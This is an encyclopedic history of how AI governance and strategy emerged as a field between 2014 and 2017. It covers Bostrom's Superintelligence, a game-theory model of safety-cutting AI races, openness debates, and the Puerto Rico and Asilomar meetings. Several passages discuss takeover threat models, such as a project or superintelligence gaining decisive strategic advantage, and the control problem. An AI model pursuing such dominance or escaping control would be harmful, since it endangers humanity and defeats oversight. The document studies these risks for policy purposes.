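# The formation of AI governance and strategy as a field, 2014 to 2017

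## The strategic questions raised by Superintelligence in 2014

AI governance is the field that studies the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2014 it had no settled name, no research agenda and almost no paid jobs, but many of its questions appeared in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a book the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published that July.

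Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that only beats everyone at chess does not qualify. An existential risk is a threat that could cause humanity's early extinction or permanently destroy its long-term potential. Bostrom feared that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would pose such a risk, because people might notice the error too late to correct it.

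The technical part of the answer is AI safety, which is research on how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. AI strategy is the study of the large choices people face as AI becomes much more powerful, including who should build it, how fast, and what to do if several groups are trying at once. Suppose that a laboratory finds a reliable way to make its systems safe, but it requires six months of extra work. Whether the laboratory does that work depends on what it expects its competitors to do in the meantime, which computer science can't settle. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) later made much the same distinction between safety, which concerns how AI is built, and governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts around it.

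### Who worked on these questions

Hardly anyone worked on these questions. Their main academic home was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, funded it with a small part of the more than £70 million he gave the university that year. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that this was enough for a few people for three years. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Anders Sandberg, who was one of those people, counts three salaried researchers besides the director. He puts the Martin money at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or a little over £200,000 a year, with another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. For much of this time AI was not FHI's main subject. Its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, and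 Sandberg admits that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, grew out of an organisation that the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. It worked mostly on AI safety and occasionally on strategy. In 2015, for example, it published a study by Katja Grace of how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. At Cambridge, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the administrator at FHI. Tallinn also helped the physicist Max Tegmark and others to found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit, in 2014.

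FHI turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, with one chapter on AI. According to Sandberg, the problem of self-improving systems turned out to be deeper and wider than anyone at FHI had expected, and the chapter grew into a research project and then a book of its own. Bostrom's colleagues discussed drafts in a study group and wrote parallel papers. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. It then hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. When the book came out, Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk.

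### The book's strategic ideas

Much of *Superintelligence* concerns the control of a single powerful system, but its strategic argument starts from the worry that one project might get so far ahead that it no longer has to bargain with anybody. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology provides this advantage depends on the period. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as *Decisive strategic advantage* points out on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

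Bostrom thinks the likelihood of such an advantage depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the transition takes days, the leading project will probably finish before a rival reaches the same stage, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably make the transition at about the same time. Much of the book's advice also depends on this speed. *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on the book, reproduces a comment by Miles Brundage, then a doctoral student working on AI policy, who noted that many of Bostrom's proposals assume low "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making an AI system smarter still. A reader who expects slow and expensive progress has less reason to fear that one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, though Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slow transition could produce one too.

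If the danger is real, Bostrom's proposed response is the principle of differential technological development, which calls for slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that lower it. A common objection is that holding back a technology is futile because somebody will invent it anyway. Bostrom replies that even if every possible technology is eventually invented, people can still influence the order in which they arrive. This order matters because a method for controlling a superintelligence is useful only if it arrives before the superintelligence does.

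Competition can disrupt the order. Bostrom says that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no actual rival. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. Such fear is enough to make a project give up safety for speed.

Bostrom's remedy is collaboration, since partners have less reason to hurry and can share what they learn about control. *Superintelligence 28* summarises the book's reasoning that it is better to start collaborating early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most, although few people then take the project seriously enough to negotiate over it. An international project might also need security so strict that it would be almost infeasible. In the meantime, Bostrom therefore proposes something less demanding, a statement of intent that he calls the common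 good principle. It holds that people should build a superintelligence only if all of humanity is to benefit, and only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". The participants in the 2017 Asilomar meeting adopted a version of it. The principle is easy to adopt partly because it requires so little of anyone now. A company could honour it by promising to share only profits above a ceiling such as a trillion dollars a year.

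### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to work out how much safety competitors would give up, using a small game-theory model. FHI issued their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, the year before *Superintelligence*.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and some number μ, then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with e = 0 therefore does not care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success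 as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and has chosen safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which is worth s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and since it then wins with that level of safety, overtaking is worth about s − Δ. The follower is indifferent when

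s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader settles at a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, because the follower would gain by overtaking a more careful leader. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. With enmity at 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4, and once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. The teams' absolute abilities do not affect the result, so a race between two closely matched teams is equally dangerous whether they are brilliant or mediocre.

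Armstrong and colleagues then vary what the teams know. When nobody knows any capability, including its own, each team weighs a slightly better chance of winning against the risk of winning with a less safe system, and ends up at s = μ/(en), again with a cap of 1. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
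|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, which surprised the three authors. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. Which kind of knowledge does more harm depends on the other numbers. When skill matters a lot (a high μ), private knowledge is less dangerous, because a reckless winner must be a weak team, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

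Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. With enmity at 0.5, going from two such teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% at μ = 5, because the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. The paper's practical advice is to build trust between teams, encourage them to merge, and steer research towards approaches in which skimping on safety brings little advantage. Steering research this way is a small-scale form of differential technological development.

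The model assumes that every unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams will need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. That seems right, and to the extent that it is, the model overstates the temptation to cut safety. The model also gives the teams no option to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that option in a two-player model where each country can choose a moratorium and nobody can be sure that a lead in capability will bring victory. Under some conditions, self-interest then favours the moratorium.

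The result about ignorance needs the most care. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption behind it by observing that AI researchers in 2013 knew their own resources but had no idea how hard the problem was. That no longer describes companies that publish test scores with each new model, so the right-hand column of the table is now more relevant. The result also does not imply that secrecy helps, because it concerns teams' ignorance of their own strength, which may calm a race, and not their uncertainty about a rival's. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), study two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace.

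### The case against calling it a race

The model assumes a race, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, asked whether people should describe AI development as one at all. Stephen Cave headed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and Ó hÉigeartaigh still ran CSER. They wrote the paper in November 2017, a few months after China's government announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. They acknowledged that the language had some basis, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and states were announcing ambitions. But they thought that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even without an actual race, because it could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance and could raise the risk of conflict. They wanted AI development described in ways that would encourage collaboration.

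The objection fits Bostrom's account better than it may seem to, because if fear of a rival is enough to create a race dynamic, people who spread that fear help to create it. In the model's terms, race rhetoric raises enmity (e). With a gap of 0.2, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though nobody's capability has changed.

Events since then have given the objection some support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how US companies used competition with China to argue for military contracts and export controls, and against regulation. By its account, "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in Washington policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, as an argument for reaching advanced AI before China. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese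 participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. The article is not independent confirmation, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". Still, the complaint from Shanghai describes the kind of harm that he and Cave had warned about.

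*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can behave exactly like racers even when going fast is not clearly good for them, even selfishly. It accepts as fair the objection that AI developers say they are racing, move fast, and expect a rival to get there first if they stop, and that a politer word for this would not change their incentives. But it resists the conclusion that they are therefore in a race. An earlier essay in TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint, thinking that a neighbour might sprint first and be less careful.

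The reply answers anyone who denies that companies compete, but it does less to support the claim that China and the United States are racing to superintelligence. Transformer notes that China's main AI plan does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level ability), although several heads of Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. The rhetoric about a race between the two countries goes beyond this evidence, and it has consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials may come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. According to Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already said of military AI that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

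Experiments can also test whether competitors give up safety under pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, worth one step, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had expected more caution where the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although the statistical support for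 that depends on which other variables the analysis includes.

Both patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned, and the 338 people whose choices they analysed were not AI developers. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, while a disaster in the model of Armstrong and colleagues hurts everyone.

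## AI strategy as a research subject at Oxford and Cambridge

In July 2015 FLI awarded $1.5 million to FHI and CSER for a joint centre dedicated to AI strategy, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), this was the largest award in a grant programme that Musk and the US funder Open Philanthropy paid for.

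### The case for making policy in advance

The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 190-word summary of the applicants' case, starts from the possibility that AI will exceed human abilities in most domains. It argues that developing such AI without regulation could be dangerous, both because irresponsible governments and other "bad actors" might misuse it and because the technology itself is powerful. It adds that policy for earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear fission, often came after they were already in use, and that catastrophic risks followed. Safety strategies for superintelligence may take decades to put in place, so the summary concludes that work on them has to begin before the technology exists.

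The argument depends mostly on the premise about decades, which the applicants qualify with "may". If a good policy took two years to design and adopt, it would be enough to watch the technology and start when it came close. The argument also assumes, though the summary doesn't say so, that policy designed now will fit the technology that eventually arrives.

A critic can reply that nobody can make policy for an unknown technology, because a law has to refer to something an official can recognise. The LessWrong post *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* gives the example of an inspector who watches a robot put strawberries on plates. The inspector can't tell from watching how powerful the same system would be if it had an unlimited goal.

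This is a good objection to drafting detailed regulation decades ahead, but a weaker one to research on questions that don't depend on how the machine works, such as who should share the gains or how quickly governments can reach an agreement. The centre's record fits this division. Its applicants had promised "policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". About three years later Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme that grew out of the centre, said the team still had no near-term recommendations that were robust and concrete enough, because the problem was so uncertain. Her remarks appear in a later update to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*.

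### What the centre did

FHI advertised three posts at the centre in December 2015. Sandberg (2015) forwarded the advertisement to a mailing list in *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*. The research fellow in AI would work on the control problem, Bostrom's name for the problem that AI safety tries to solve, and needed a technical background. The fellow in AI policy would analyse the social and economic effects of future technologies and the options for responding to them. The fellow in AI strategy would judge which technologies, possible in theory but not yet developed, might affect the course of AI. FHI did not specify an academic background for the strategy post, presumably because no discipline trained people for it.

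Brundage took the policy post in 2016. FHI also hired Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who soon moved to DeepMind, and Carrick Flynn, a Yale law graduate who worked as a project manager.

Kumar lists three publications from the centre's first year: Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development, a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons for AI from the making of the atomic bomb, and a technical paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on how to interrupt a learning system without affecting what it learns. Ord also presented early work on arms races, in which he suggested that fully rational competitors might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice.

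The centre's staff and their colleagues also talked to governments. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s annual review for 2016 records that Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to a UK House of Commons committee. In October the committee recommended a standing commission on AI, citing a supporting submission from FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2017 Brundage began a paper on verifiable and enforceable agreements about AI safety, according to the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017).

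### CSER and the Leverhulme Centre

In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust offered £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). This was about £1 million a year, roughly five times what FHI had received from James Martin in its early years. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explains that CSER had developed the proposal with a Cambridge humanities centre, but that CFI would stand alone. Price became CFI's director. Its partners were Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and it planned at least ten postdoctoral posts.

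CSER was interested in AI mainly as a source of catastrophic risk. CFI also studied this risk, along with autonomous weapons, the different kinds of intelligence, and the opportunities that AI might bring. A researcher who considered superintelligence far-fetched could therefore still find a reason to join CFI. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quotes Bostrom welcoming the support for a "fledgling field".

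By the end of 2017 the two Cambridge centres had done a modest amount of work on AI policy. CSER had held a four-day workshop with FHI on responsible AI development in 2016, and both centres helped to organise the 2017 workshop on malicious uses of AI. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a meeting in the UK parliament in July 2017 at which Shahar Avin of CSER spoke alongside Bostrom. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper against the rhetoric of an AI race that November. CFI had barely begun, since it had expected its research posts to start only in April 2017.

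### Should AI research be open?

In December 2015 Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI, a laboratory that made openness part of its identity. Musk argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible" to have it. Bostrom examined this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper he finished in April 2016 and published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He defined openness as releasing all relevant source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

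Bostrom favours openness in the short term. Once code exists, sharing it lets more people use it at almost no cost. The effect on new research is harder to predict. A company that cannot keep its inventions to itself earns less from them and may invest less. But able young researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and laboratories that share results waste less effort repeating each other's work. He guesses that a laboratory that chooses to be more open speeds up progress a little, while a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down. He expects faster progress to do more good than harm in this period, for example by reducing the estimated 1.2 million road deaths a year.

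Bostrom worries more about the long-term effects. He considers both the control problem and what he calls the political problem, how to ensure that those who wield advanced AI use it for the common good. (By January 2017 he was calling this the governance problem, as in the title of the slides he presented as the centre's director, *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem* (Bostrom 2017).) If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. In Bostrom's example, making a finished system safe takes another six months. A project with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but a project with a month's lead would lose first place to somebody less careful. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system run a hundred times slower.

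In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by the teams' enmity, so halving the lead halves the safety. Openness could shrink the lead, but it may also reduce enmity. Bostrom observes that developers have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. If openness halved both the lead and the enmity, safety in the model would stay the same.

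A project could publish freely in the early years, when most of what it reveals would spread anyway, and become secretive near the end. This would secure the short-term benefits of sharing without tightening the final race. But a project that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing, so its promise to share is hard to believe. OpenAI illustrates the problem, since its strongest models are now closed.

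Openness also lets outsiders check a project's safety work, which matters because developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, where they get constant feedback. It makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits. But agreement on anything may be harder in a world with many powerful developers, which could be disastrous if some future weapon is cheap to build and nearly impossible to defend against. Bostrom concludes that openness about safety methods and goals is good, openness about capabilities has mixed effects, and openness about code and science probably increases existential risk if it lasts into the final stages of development.

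His conclusion depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a stronger reason to want superintelligence soon, and openness may bring it sooner. Not everyone who worried about AI shared his emphasis. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create advanced AI.

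The question has since become more practical, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has released the numbers that training produced. The best of these now trail the best closed models by months. If the company with the best closed model stopped for six months, as in Bostrom's example, it would keep its lead over them only if the gap were longer than six months.

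A gap of months makes Bostrom's worry about pausing more urgent, although the leading companies' true lead is longer because they have stronger models that they have not released. Openness may not have caused the small gap, since rivals can also catch up by buying computing power and doing their own research. Releasing weights is only partial openness, because a developer can still keep its data and training methods secret. But a release is hard to reverse, because even if a company keeps its next model closed, it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

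### Policy for a technology nobody has seen

In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (December 2016), Bostrom, Flynn and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe looked for properties of a good policy for superintelligence that they could identify without knowing how it would work. They assume, rather than argue, that superintelligence may arrive this century, and ask what would make policy different in that case. They revised the paper in 2018 as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

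People disagree about what policy is for, so the revised paper considers only changes of emphasis. Let X be the weight a person now gives to an objective, such as economic equality, and let Y be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances the person should give the objective a new weight, f<sub>Y</sub>(X). In the simplest case, f adds the same amount to everyone's X. A socialist and a libertarian would still disagree about equality, but both would move in the same direction. The three authors compare this to a vector field, which is like a map with an arrow at every point. They concede that if the circumstances pushed each ideology in a different direction, f would be just a list of separate answers, one for each ideology.

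They derive twelve desiderata in this way:

| Special circumstance | What deserves more weight |
|---|---|
| AI could bring vast wealth and much longer lives | Reaching safe superintelligence, soon enough for people now alive to benefit |
| AI could destroy humanity | Affordable safety techniques and general caution |
| Failures of global coordination could be catastrophic | The ability to take drastic stabilising measures if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe |
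| Change could outrun institutions | Order and the avoidance of conflict |
| Everyone bears the risk, with or without their consent | A share of the benefits for everyone |
| Generosity could become extremely cheap | At least a tiny share of resources for values that few people oppose |
| Wealth and power could become concentrated or change hands suddenly | Continuity |
| Digital minds may be able to suffer | Preventing their mistreatment |
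| Digital minds could multiply very quickly | A coordinated population policy |
| The decisions would be unfamiliar and technical | Wisdom, technical understanding and thinking from first principles |
| Events could move very fast | Quick decisions, or the ability to slow AI down |
| Existing norms could stop making sense | The ability to adapt them |

The case for sharing the benefits bases the common good principle on fairness. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would still bear part of the risk, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to have part of the gains. The paper calls its desideratum about cheap generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. In its example, 5% of the economy's output would give every person $40,000 a year. That would take an economy 50 to 75 times the size of world output in 2017,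 or about six doublings. At that size, whether the rich gave anything at all would matter more than whether they gave 1% or 10%.

People with very different politics could accept both of these arguments. They may disagree about drastic stabilising measures, which might mean intensive surveillance worldwide or a single global authority. Somebody who thinks that such an authority would itself be the greatest danger may want to move in the opposite direction. The paper would allow such measures only if catastrophe were otherwise unavoidable, but somebody would have to build the capacity for them beforehand, and it could then be misused.

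The list also does not rank its desiderata, although fast progress and caution can easily conflict. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* expresses uncertainty about how many of the important desiderata the list covers and why it was worth drawing up at that stage. Bostrom and colleagues show that people can discuss the aims of policy before a technology exists, which answers part of the objection to the centre's proposal. But they leave concrete policies to later work, so an official still would not know what to regulate.

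### Malicious uses of AI

Another way to deal with an unknown technology is to look only a few years ahead. On 19 and 20 February 2017 Brundage and Avin chaired a workshop in Oxford on "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which FHI, CSER and CFI organised. More than 30 experts attended (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). They included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, along with people from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. On the first day they discussed threats and then defences. On the second, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable.

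The report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), followed a year later. It covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*).

Their central point about digital security was that AI could lower the labour cost of attacks. A fraudster can send one crude email to a million people, or spend hours researching a single victim and write something far more convincing. If AI does the research and writing, the fraudster can send convincing emails to many people. For physical security, the authors considered swarms of thousands of tiny drones, which people could not feasibly steer by remote control. For political security, they considered mass surveillance, faked videos and tailored propaganda.

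*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take possible misuse seriously, that the field borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people join the discussion. These recommendations are hard to disagree with, but they make it hard for a government to know when it has done enough.

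The report's proposals for further research are more specific. One is assessing a new capability's risks before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud. This proposal qualifies Bostrom's view, from less than two years earlier, that almost any extra openness is desirable in the near term. Another proposal is central access licensing, in which people use a system on its provider's computers, under the provider's terms, without receiving the code. Companies now commonly offer their closed models this way. Brundage and colleagues also noted that an attacker might reconstruct a model by studying its answers, and that the provider, or somebody working there, might misuse the system.

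Some participants in the workshop thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. The paper mentions this view but does not pursue it, because it covers only direct malicious use. For the same reason, it leaves out a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, which it describes as real, important and urgent.

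## Beneficial AI, transformative AI and the support of researchers and funders

The Oxford and Cambridge centres could study how to handle advanced AI but were not building it. To have any influence, they needed the attention of AI researchers, many of whom had a reputation for dismissing the subject, and they needed funders who would pay for more than a handful of posts. The idea of "beneficial AI" helped to win over the researchers, and the field's largest funder used the term "transformative AI" to make its case.

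### The Puerto Rico meeting

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to CRASSH, a humanities centre in Cambridge, CSER helped to organise the meeting and Jaan Tallinn funded it. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule, so nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers the effect of AI on jobs, when and how people might create human-level AI, and whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was a real possibility. The last morning was about law. The organisers observed that if driverless cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved.

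The attendees included Bostrom, Musk, Yudkowsky, DeepMind's three founders, Google's general counsel and several economists. Even someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could have had a professional reason to go.

The open letter that came out of the meeting was just as accommodating. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Essentially everyone at the meeting had signed by the end, according to FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). Thousands of others signed later. Signatories did not have to think the danger was close, and CRASSH's article on the letter put human-level AI decades or possibly centuries away. The signatures therefore show that research on AI's risks had become respectable, but not how many researchers shared Bostrom's fears.

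A longer document on research priorities accompanied the letter. Its questions on law, ethics and policy mostly concerned the near future: who is liable when a driverless car causes harm, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, how privacy should limit the analysis of surveillance data, and how governments could help people who lose their jobs to automation. Its longer-term questions were largely technical, and it had little on race dynamics or on who should control a superintelligence.

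### The first grants

At the end of the meeting Musk announced a gift of $10 million to FLI for research. FLI's call for proposals drew about 300 applications, which asked for a total of about $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). It invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and in July chose 37 teams to receive about $7 million. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million.)

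Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this after deciding that FLI would otherwise have to reject good proposals. It believed the competition was the first to offer money explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and it wanted the academics who applied to feel that applying had been worth their time.

About a fifth of the total went to the joint Oxford and Cambridge strategy centre. Other grants for policy and strategy were much smaller. Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk Hopes These Researchers Can Save Us from Superintelligent AI* reports that Peter Asaro of the New School received $116,974 to study who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or hurts someone. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes a project by Seth Baum to map the steps by which people might build a superintelligence and estimate which interventions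 would help. Heather Roff studied human control over weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled how to divide effort between near and distant problems.

In a review a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy counted six grants for policy and strategy and thought it probably would not have funded any of them directly, though it had not examined them in depth. FLI reported that the whole programme had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and that its grantees had organised or joined 87 workshops. These figures measure activity better than usefulness. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some applicants would describe the work they were already doing as AI safety. Many projects ran for three years on only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

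### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, two years after the Puerto Rico meeting, FLI held a second meeting at Asilomar in California to find out whether AI researchers could agree on principles. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a list, and revised it after surveying the people they had invited. At the meeting, small groups proposed new principles and rewrote old ones, sometimes producing several rival versions. FLI then asked all the participants about every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

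Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told a reporter that this was an attempt to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*). A 90% threshold is a good way to find common ground in such a group, but it also lets any faction of more than 10% block a proposal, so demanding proposals are the least likely to survive.

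The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), on race dynamics, is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The eighteenth opposes an arms race, but only in lethal autonomous weapons. The last is Bostrom's common good principle, that superintelligence should benefit all humanity, with the added words "rather than one state or organization". Taken seriously, those words rule out a national project to build superintelligence for that nation's advantage.

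Signing committed nobody to any particular action. The principles do not specify which safety standards teams should keep or make anyone responsible for checking. A company could sign the fifth principle and keep racing on the grounds that its competitors had refused to cooperate. Signatories also did not have to agree on what mattered. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but said that the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He thought this distracted from nearer problems such as job losses and terrorists' use of AI.

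The principles did give people words to quote against a developer that ignored them. FLI later asked for much more. In 2023 it called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and in 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it would be safe.

### Karnofsky's case for transformative AI

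Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had long thought AI risk important but doubted that anyone could usefully work on it yet. In May 2016 he announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year.

He needed a term for the kind of AI he meant. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. A second, more detailed definition requires at least one of three things:

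- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI that could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages, at about the same cost as people.
- Surveillance, weapons or another technology based on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Unlike a superintelligence, a transformative system may lack many human abilities. A program that could only design and interpret experiments might qualify if it sped up science enough. This makes the term useful to a funder, who cares more about the effects of AI than its resemblance to a mind. Transformative AI is also more likely to arrive early because there are more ways to qualify. The drawback is that people may be unable to tell whether a system meets the first definition until the transition is well under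 way.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%. For comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

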